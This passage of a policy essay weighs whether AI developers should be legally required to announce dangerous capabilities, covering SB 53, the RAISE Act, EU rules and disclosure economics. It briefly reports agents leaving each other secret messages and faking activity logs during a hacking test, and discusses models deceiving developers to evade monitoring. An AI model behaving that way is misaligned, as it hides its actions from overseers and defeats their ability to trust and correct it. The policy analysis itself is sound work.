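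Quarterly reports can also arrive late. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement, so California could have received its first summary covering the model after Anthropic had published the system card.

Anthropic's own policy went further than any of these laws. The version in force in March 2026 committed Anthropic to a public discussion within 30 days of deploying certain models internally, if they posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, puts the earliest possible deadline at 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic published its analysis. The post reaches no conclusion on whether the duty applied, because the policy did not define "significant" or set a date for deciding whether a model qualified.

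### What would have changed in the five cases?

The table below assumes that each law was in force, that the model exceeded the law's computing threshold, and that the developer published the same material it did in reality.

| Case | 2023 executive order | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Act and Code | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Test results to the government | Nothing public in December; a report at the April release | Notice to the Commission; Model Report for the April release | Same information, no sooner |
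| ASL-3 activation, May 2025 | Test results to the government | A report on release day; reasons for material policy changes within 30 days | Model Report for the release | Almost the same, with perhaps clearer notice of the policy changes |
| Biology warning, June 2025 | Training plans and test results to the government | No public forecast | An estimate of when models would reach a higher risk tier, to the AI Office | Same under the American rules; possibly a rough date under the Code |
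| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test results to the government | A report once partners got access, if that was deployment | Model Report if Anthropic placed the model on the EU market | Same information, perhaps weeks sooner |
| Mathematics results, 2026 | Training plans and test results to the government | Confidential summaries of any internal risk assessments | Notice to the Commission for models meant for the EU market; Model Report at release | Same information, no sooner |

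The executive order was in force when OpenAI previewed o3, and SB 53 was in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and when the mathematics results came out. Most of the table's other entries describe what a law would have required had it applied. Even where the EU's rules had begun to apply, models that were on the market before August 2025, such as o3 and Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

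No law would have addressed the main problem with the o3 preview, which was that customers never got the system that earned the high scores. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a safety framework, but not about puzzle scores. OpenAI gave the preview models to outside researchers only for safety testing, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. The law therefore would not have required OpenAI to publish a risk assessment until it released o3 in April, when it published one anyway.

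Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 activation was much more detailed than the summaries SB 53 requires. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, and explained this only in a changelog at the end of the policy. SB 53 requires developers to publish justifications for material policy changes "clearly and conspicuously", so a regulator could have objected to that placement if the change was material. But no law would have required Anthropic to announce that its biological-weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations. If its framework had promised to run them on those conversations, the gap could have been a violation, but outsiders would still have had to discover it.

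The biology warning is the only case in which a law calls for the same kind of statement. A company that signs the Code must include in its safety framework an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. Such an estimate would have fixed the main weakness of OpenAI's June post, which gave no date. However, the estimate would go to the AI Office, and the public would see it only if OpenAI chose or was required to publish that part of its framework.

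These laws cover almost none of the mathematics results because a proof is not dangerous by itself. A risk assessment of the model that produced the proof could still be very important, but only a government would see it before the model's release.

The laws would have helped more with the missing and late system cards of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, calling the model experimental, but SB 53 makes no exception for experimental products that the public can use. xAI could not have waited six weeks to publish its results for Grok 4 if the model was above the threshold and the company counted as a large developer. GPT-4.1 may have been too small to count as a frontier model, so SB 53 might not have applied to it. SB 53 would not have required a public report on a model that a company cancels before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

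### Was sharing Mythos Preview with partners "deployment"?

SB 53 made part of the Mythos Preview system card compulsory if the model was deployed as the law defines it. Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but not "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

Anthropic's partners were third parties, and the definition does not require access for the general public. The argument therefore depends on the primary purpose of the partners' access. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the partners would use the model "as part of their defensive security work" and that more than 40 other organisations could "scan and secure" their own and open-source software. These organisations were using the model to evaluate software, not evaluating the model itself. Anthropic also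 set a price for usage beyond the free credits, as a company would for a product.

The access that Anthropic announced on 7 April was probably deployment under SB 53. Anthropic could reply that it was only previewing the model to a small group, in what it called a "limited research access program", and that it learned a good deal about the model from how partners used it. But almost every software company learns from how customers use its products, so if that were enough, the exception would cover most releases.

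It is harder to settle whether Anthropic published the card on time. It did so on 7 April, in time for any organisation that got the model that day, but some launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. If their early access was deployment, the card was weeks late. Anthropic would have a better defence for the early access than for the later access, because a company may well give partners a model first to find out how well it works. Outsiders would need to see the early agreements and know what the partners did to judge this. Neither a court nor California's attorney general appears to have ruled on the question.

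The LessWrong post makes a similar argument about Anthropic's own policy, which required a risk discussion when the company "publicly" deployed a much more capable model. The author thinks the launch partners' early access probably counted as public deployment. A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that a member of the general public can use the model. That defence is reasonable under the policy but does not work under SB 53, which defines "deploy" without the word "public".

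Even if SB 53 applied, Anthropic could have complied with a far shorter document. The law required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments under the company's framework, but not the mathematics and programming scores, the staff impressions or most of the other material in the 244 pages. It covered the hacking tests only to the extent that they were part of those assessments. The law did not require the launch post, which contained the claim about "thousands" of serious flaws. SB 53 might have required a new report in May, when a stronger version of Mythos Preview appeared, but only if partners received that version and the changes were substantial under criteria that developers set in their own frameworks.

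European law is less clear. CMS has little doubt that Mythos Preview carries systemic risk as the EU defines it, but doubts that the EU had authority over it. It suggests that Anthropic could use the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption seems a poor fit for partners who were using the model to secure their own products. If Anthropic supplied the model to an organisation in the EU as part of its business, even for free, it would be hard to argue that the model was not on the EU market.

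### Has anyone enforced these laws?

There is some evidence that companies are publishing the documents SB 53 requires. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. Developers' system cards can also serve as transparency reports. It is much harder to tell whether companies are following their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check this, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

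In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. The framework called for protections against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, once a model reached High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said these applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

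OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of that kind of independence. It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's system card on the day of release. That was a weak way to clarify a legally binding document, especially since SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend the framework itself and publish its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

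Under the law, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official from the office said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Legislators had narrowed three of the law's four categories of incident so that they require actual harm, such as a death or an injury.

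The fourth category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking ability, which was not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. The state could therefore have argued that the breach was reportable, but it would still have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood Research published their detailed account of the agents' behaviour in late August, so the official may not have known all this at the hearing.

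A report to the state would have been confidential, so the public would not have learned anything sooner, but officials could have learned of the breach before Hugging Face announced it. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it defines this kind of incident identically, so the same question would have come up under that law.

At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the breach, and The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes his office's efforts to hire more experts. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

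The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only each state's attorney general can seek these penalties. SB 53 also lets employees who handle safety risks sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, but the Commission got that power only on 2 August 2026, after every case in the table except most of the mathematics results.

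Official information about compliance will remain limited. From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports on critical incidents and whistleblower complaints, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. New York's first report is due in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident information.

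### Could federal law override the states?

As of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, so most of the American duties described above depend on state laws that Congress could override. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the legal news service Mondaq. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

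Several proposals in Congress would have gone further. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes another House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

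Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had supported SB 53, so it may not have meant to remove the duties that law created, but the wording could still have done so.

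A federal law that replaced the state laws could keep the current duties and apply them nationwide if it required its own release-day reports. Without that requirement, system cards would become voluntary again under U.S. law, and the confidential summaries of internal risk would end. Companies that sell in Europe would still have to send Model Reports to the AI Office, but the public might see only a summary, or nothing.

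Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could still veto a bill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same month the new Congress takes over, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

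## What are the arguments for and against a duty to announce?

The main argument against a duty to announce is that companies will make announcements without one. A company that can prove good news usually wants to, and the public can then infer that companies that keep quiet probably have worse news. This argument holds only under certain conditions, and AI companies meet few of them.

### Why silence can be bad news

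The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in separate papers in 1981. In a simple example, each company has a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Buyers can't see the quality, so they pay what they expect the product to be worth. A company can prove its quality for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

Suppose companies' products are worth between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and buyers can't tell them apart. If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50, so any company above 50 would do better by proving its quality. Once those companies do, buyers know that the silent ones are below 50 and pay them only 25, so the companies above 25 disclose too. The same thing happens at 12.5, 6.25 and so on, until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this "unravelling". If it always happened,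 a legal duty to disclose would add nothing.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two reasons why unravelling can stop early. The first is that disclosure may be costly. Suppose it costs 10, so a company of quality q that speaks ends up with q − 10. If every company below some cut-off t stays silent, buyers pay the silent ones t/2, the average for that group. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

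t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Companies below 20, a fifth of the total, therefore stay silent and get 10 each. A company of quality 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, while one of quality 30 gets 20. Buyers can't tell a silent company of quality 19 from one of quality 1. If the cost of disclosing doubled, the cut-off would rise to 40.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows, however, that a cost silences a company only if it outweighs the benefit of speaking. If the only possible qualities were 0, 50 and 100, all equally likely, a cost of 10 would silence only the worst company. The middle one would get 40 by speaking and 25 by staying silent like the worst. By the same logic, an AI company might keep quiet about a small advance but announce a large one, even if both announcements would bring the same trouble from rivals and journalists.

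The second reason is that buyers may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of the companies have never measured their quality. Out of 100 companies, 50 know nothing and are worth 50 on average. Another t/2 companies know that they are below the cut-off, and these are worth t/2 on average. A company at the cut-off is now indifferent when

t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2), so t ≈ 41

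Buyers now can't tell companies below 41 from companies that haven't measured their quality, so they pay them 41 instead of almost nothing. If 90% of companies had measured their quality, the cut-off would fall to about 24.

### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

The theory requires claims that the audience can check. Anyone with a computer can check a machine-readable proof, and an outside body can run a benchmark. But if a company says it looked for a dangerous ability and found none, outsiders usually have to take its word.

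The audience must also know that the company has information. The public can assume that a frontier developer has tested its models, but it doesn't know which tests the developer ran or which models it has. Outsiders had never heard of OpenAI's internal prototype before the Hugging Face breach, so they could not have inferred anything from the company's silence about it. The gap between 41 and 24 in the example suggests a fairly easy remedy. If companies had to list the dangerous-capability tests they had run on all their models, even without the results, readers would have much better grounds for suspicion when a result was missing.

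People must also be suspicious enough of silence, and experiments suggest that they often aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet. These players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. The other players often trusted silence too much, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this quite accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the others to react.

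Players in a laboratory are a poor substitute for professional investors or regulators, who have more at stake and more experience. But the result on feedback fits the AI industry well. People can learn to distrust silence if they regularly find out what was withheld, and the public rarely finds out what an AI company has withheld.

A suspicious audience also needs some way to penalize a company for staying silent. In the theory, buyers do this by paying less. But people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published its model card, and they may not have known or cared that it was missing.

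### Which findings would a company rather announce?

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is, but an AI company's audiences have different interests. A high score in mathematics is good news for investors and customers. Evidence that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon may be bad news for regulators, who could restrict the model. One would therefore expect companies to announce impressive abilities more readily than dangerous ones, though this is an inference from the theory and not evidence of any particular company's motives.

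The o3 preview fits the prediction, since OpenAI published test scores without a risk rating. Hacking ability is harder to classify because it both alarms governments and impresses customers. A company that finds this ability in its model has good reason to announce it with a plan for protecting people, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.

The theory predicts that companies will be least open about findings that make them look bad, such as evidence that models can easily fool a monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to be similarly reluctant to disclose tests that reveal weak safeguards. But they also say that a company may want to be seen as "best in class" on safety, especially once a competitor has published more than it has, and that openness can earn the trust of governments. These pressures may explain why Anthropic reported so much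 bad news about itself in August 2026.

Companies may also be more willing to give dates for recent findings than for older ones. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, people with fresh information pay to prove how fresh it is, while those whose information is old enough stay silent. Anthropic, for example, gave the discovery date for its 3-SAT method, which it published promptly. A company that had waited a year would have much less reason to mention the date.

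### A duty to disclose what, but not how

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. But they jointly proposed four transparency measures in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024).

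The first proposal is the closest to a duty to announce. Under this proposal, a developer should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability. It could also report through the US government's AI Safety Institute, which could publish the news without naming the company.

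The other three proposals would give the public more context. Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish their reasons for thinking a model won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts removed, so that scientists could criticise the reasoning. No regulator would have to approve it. Employees who reported serious risks would get legal protection. Ball and Kokotajlo thought companies could adopt each measure voluntarily or governments could require it.

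Two people who disagreed about regulation both argued that the public can't sensibly decide whether to regulate AI if it doesn't know what companies are building. It might pass a clumsy law that does harm, or do nothing when it should have acted. They may have been able to agree on this because the argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous.

The first proposal deals directly with the announcement lag, unlike a report on release day. Its main weakness is that it relies on the company's own safety framework. Anthropic removed hacking from its framework in February 2026, the same month its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. A rule that followed the framework might not have required Anthropic to announce the model's hacking ability. A government could avoid this problem by writing its own short list of capabilities, though it would have to keep the list up to date.

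It may also be hard to tell when a company has "observed" a capability. Anthropic never showed that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent. Read strictly, the proposal would have required no announcement in either case. The rule would work better if the duty began when a company could no longer rule out the capability, because companies already have to decide whether they can rule it out when they choose safeguards.

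If companies could announce anonymously, their announcements would be less useful to competitors and less embarrassing for them, which should make them more willing to report. But readers couldn't judge whether an unnamed company had adequate safeguards or a record of exaggeration. There are also so few frontier developers that people would probably guess which one it was.

### The argument against building AGI in secret

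Kokotajlo made a more ambitious argument in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He expects the leaders of any project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret for months while they use it to build something better. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that the systems pursue the wrong goals and this group fails to notice. If the systems turned out to be safe, the same group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

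He used to think that openness would be worse, because an announcement would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now believes they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects China's government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

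Events in 2026 give his view about rivals some support. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling a comparable model, almost certainly too soon to have built it in response. But OpenAI was already close behind, so we can't infer from this case how a company further back would react.

Kokotajlo proposes remedies that go well beyond an announcement, though he is less sure of them than of the problem. Once models reached certain scores, a company would publish its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models its own staff were using. It would also publish an up-to-date explanation of why it thought the public was safe, and let employees criticise it publicly.

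An announcement alone would therefore meet only part of his concern, because it would warn people that a small group controlled a very powerful system but wouldn't let outside scientists examine it. His argument is also much stronger for AGI than for a modest improvement in some dangerous skill. However, a duty to announce AGI has to exist before AGI does, and companies and governments would probably handle it better if they had practised on less important findings.

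In 2026 the AI Futures Project went much further, recommending "total research transparency" as part of a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Companies would publish nearly all their research, including algorithms and code, but keep model weights and some training data secret. The group argues that governments would no longer depend on the companies they regulate for technical advice. It also thinks companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret. The group accepts that some algorithms would reach secret projects, which is a serious drawback if other countries don't follow the same rules.

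Even people who doubt that such a plan could happen may sympathise with the problem behind it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about risks at AI companies welcomed the idea. The post complains that, under present norms, evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every "scrap of information" they want to publish. Under total transparency, companies would instead have to justify keeping something secret.

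### Promises that companies can rewrite

A duty would also be harder to change than a promise. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments show how little a promise can bind a company. Sixteen companies originally made the commitments and four joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025.

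A company can still weaken a framework after publishing it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

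These conditions make the clause much less alarming, and by promising to acknowledge any change, OpenAI is promising to inform the public. The clause also has some logic, because expensive safeguards on one model prevent less harm if an equally dangerous model is available without them. But OpenAI would decide whether the conditions had been met, and it could rewrite them. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem with disclosure, that a company might cite a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own need no improvement.

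Anthropic has changed its policy repeatedly. In the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, it dropped its promise about ASL-4 and narrowed its security standard. In February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. The new version removed one trigger for an announcement, the hacking threshold, and added another, a duty to discuss the risks of certain internal deployments.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a policy. Anthropic wrote its first one in 2023, when nobody knew much about how dangerous abilities would develop, and treating every detail as permanent would have been foolish. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because the rule was flawed or because it was inconvenient, particularly when the change comes just before the old rule would have applied.

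Competition could lead companies to change their safety policies more often when it is convenient. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Transformer in 2025 that companies were "likely to end up breaking" their policies, at least in spirit, if AI became highly risky within a few years. She thought they would not have enough time to prepare the safeguards.

### Law as a minimum

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued for a position between voluntary disclosure and detailed regulation. It proposed that the law require the largest developers to do roughly what the leading ones already did. They would have to publish a safety framework and certify that they were following it. They would also have to publish a system card when they released a model, and update it if they substantially revised the model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so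 existing whistleblower protections would cover people who reported it.

Anthropic's proposal would exempt small companies. The company gave example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. It opposed rigid technical standards because model testing methods go out of date within months.

Anthropic's best argument is that a law would prevent companies from rewriting their promises and withdrawing voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful. Companies could still publish more than the minimum, and a secretive company would have less of an advantage over an open one.

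The plan would have required fewer changes from Anthropic than from most of its competitors, because Anthropic was already doing most of what it proposed. It tied system cards to release, as companies already did. A law based on that practice would have prohibited releasing a model without a card, but it would have allowed a company to use a dangerous model internally for months without telling the public. Anthropic's existing practice helps explain this gap, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

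Companies might also treat any proposed standard as the most they need to do, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. A company's lawyers may advise against volunteering anything beyond the legal requirement, because a regulator could use the extra information against the company. A law could reduce this risk by protecting honest extra disclosures from penalties for minor errors.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, the nonprofit METR called on companies to publish policies on how they would disclose dangerous capabilities, including those of unreleased models. METR accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and didn't ask companies to share everything. A law that required each company to have such a policy would leave the timing of announcements to the company, but outsiders would know in advance what to expect and could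 notice when the company broke its policy.

### When should a report be due?

Some supporters of transparency object to tying reports to releases. Releases are already complicated and hurried, so staff will probably rush anything that could delay them. The people best able to assess the risks may then spend their time finishing paperwork for a deadline. Such a rule also encourages the idea that the danger begins on release day, and it does not cover models that a company never releases.

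These are good reasons to require reports on a schedule instead, perhaps every three months. The rules could also require a company to report on an unreleased model if it was much more capable than anything the company sold and staff had used it for longer than a set period. This would remove the pressure to finish before a launch, and it would cover prototypes such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

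The disadvantage is that a finding might wait three months for the next report. Until then, the public would have to judge the newest models by what it knew about older ones. That is reasonable when models improve slowly and companies keep their safeguards well ahead of current abilities, but less so when progress speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, three months now brings about as much progress as six months used to.

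Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use those models changes significantly. Regulators can easily enforce a fixed date. A report prompted by a change is more useful, but it depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that it matters. Reports could be short confirmations when little had changed and full assessments after a large jump in ability.

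For the most serious findings, a company could issue a short warning first and publish its analysis later. It needs weeks to write a good system card, but it could announce within days that it was now treating a model as dangerous. The company would be under much less pressure to rush, because the first notice would not have to explain much.

### Would companies test less?

A duty to disclose bad news may encourage companies not to look for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can choose whether to investigate the risks of their products. In the model, consumers are better off if firms have to disclose whatever information they have. But firms learn more about risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about unfavourable results, so society could be better off without the duty.

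Perhaps the most serious economic objection is that a company might look less closely for dangers if it had to announce what it found. An undiscovered danger is worse than one the company discovers and keeps to itself, because the company can at least act on what it knows. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about how closely AI companies would examine their internal practices if they had to publish their findings.

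Lawmakers could require testing as well as disclosure, as European law does for the most powerful models. This helps, but a law can't easily ensure that the testing is thorough. A company could run an easy test or stop as soon as it got a reassuring answer. Independent evaluators could run some of the tests, which would give the company less control over how thorough they were.

The objection also applies more to some tests than to others. Companies will keep testing models on programming and mathematics because they need those scores to improve and sell their products. They have much less commercial reason to pay for a trial of whether novices can plan a biological attack. A duty to disclose would probably discourage this second kind of test most, even though it matters more for public safety.

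However, the voluntary system has not clearly produced many of these trials either. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with one. Other companies may have run trials without publishing the results, as Polinsky and Shavell's model would predict, but outsiders cannot tell. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting outside reviewers keep some findings confidential, which would make companies less afraid of scrutiny. Companies would then have less reason to avoid running trials, though they would still have to disclose their most dangerous findings to someone.

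### Would announcements help rivals and attackers?

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information from competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a training run could reach rivals long before the product did. If a company announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same.

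Ball and Kokotajlo distinguish between what a model can do and how the company built it, which answers much of this objection. A rival that learns of a capability still has to work out how to reproduce it. But researchers waste less effort once they know that a goal is achievable, and investors may put more money into catching up. Delaying the announcement by a few weeks or publishing approximate figures instead of exact ones would protect part of the company's lead.

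The security objection is stronger. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, acknowledges that publishing more about biology tests can increase trust and help other researchers repeat them. But it warns that such reports could draw attention to ways of misusing AI and so increase the risks the tests are meant to measure.

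Companies can reduce this danger by publishing the conclusion and withholding the details, as OpenAI did in its biology warning of June 2025. But a would-be attacker can still learn from even a short announcement that a model is worth trying. That risk is much smaller if the model is still unavailable or its safeguards already work, which is one argument for announcing before release.

Governments and defenders may need more detail than is safe to publish. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments already provide for this, as Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. A legal duty could likewise require a brief public notice and a fuller confidential report. The public would then know that the report existed and could press officials to act on it.

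Kokotajlo thinks companies and governments tend to exaggerate how much announcements would harm security. He expects China's government to learn most of the same information anyway, by spying and hacking, and he doubts that publishing a safety argument would help it build AI faster. His argument is plausible for a powerful government but not for a small terrorist group, which can't spy on an AI company as easily. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for details that would help amateurs than for facts that mainly interest rival states.

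### What companies could disclose, and who would check it

Charnock and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for disclosing information about internal models. They would give the public a general account and send the sensitive parts to regulators or independent evaluators.

| Subject | For the public | For regulators or evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broadly how far internal models exceed public ones; scores on a few benchmarks | Exact computing power devoted to internal models |
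| Use | General kinds of work, such as programming or producing training data | Which parts of training the models work on, and how independently |
| Safeguards | A general description of monitoring and other protections | Details that could help someone evade them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses and how staff can report problems | Which employees have access; details of audits |

They recognise that companies may not want to provide all this at once, so they suggest four priorities. A company should describe the worrying behaviour it monitors for and how it would respond. It should explain broadly how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, and what safeguards those internal models have. It should also report how many of the changes to its training systems human experts review, and how they review them.

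Only the second of these is strictly about capabilities, but it could matter a lot. A one-sentence announcement that an internal model was far better at hacking than anything on sale would have warned the public about Claude Mythos Preview without revealing any flaws. The other three would help readers judge how worried to be, because the same ability is more dangerous in a model that works unsupervised for days than in one whose work people check.

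Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's report could still understate the risks if nobody outside can check its internal models. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could embarrass them later. That may be too optimistic, since the record can embarrass a company only if the truth comes out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) proposes regular outside assessments of whole companies, without waiting for a model's release. METR wants the whole industry to adopt them. The four companies in the first trial received a draft of the report a week before publication, for information only, and their agreements with METR gave them no right to approve the final version.

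METR openly described its concessions to get the companies to take part. Any company could have left without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. METR generally mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions.

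METR called for clearer standards on what companies should tell the assessor and the public. Governments, unlike METR, could put such standards into law and stop companies from quietly withdrawing from assessments. An assessor with a legal right of access would also have less reason to worry about offending a company, although it would still need the company's staff to explain what the models were doing.
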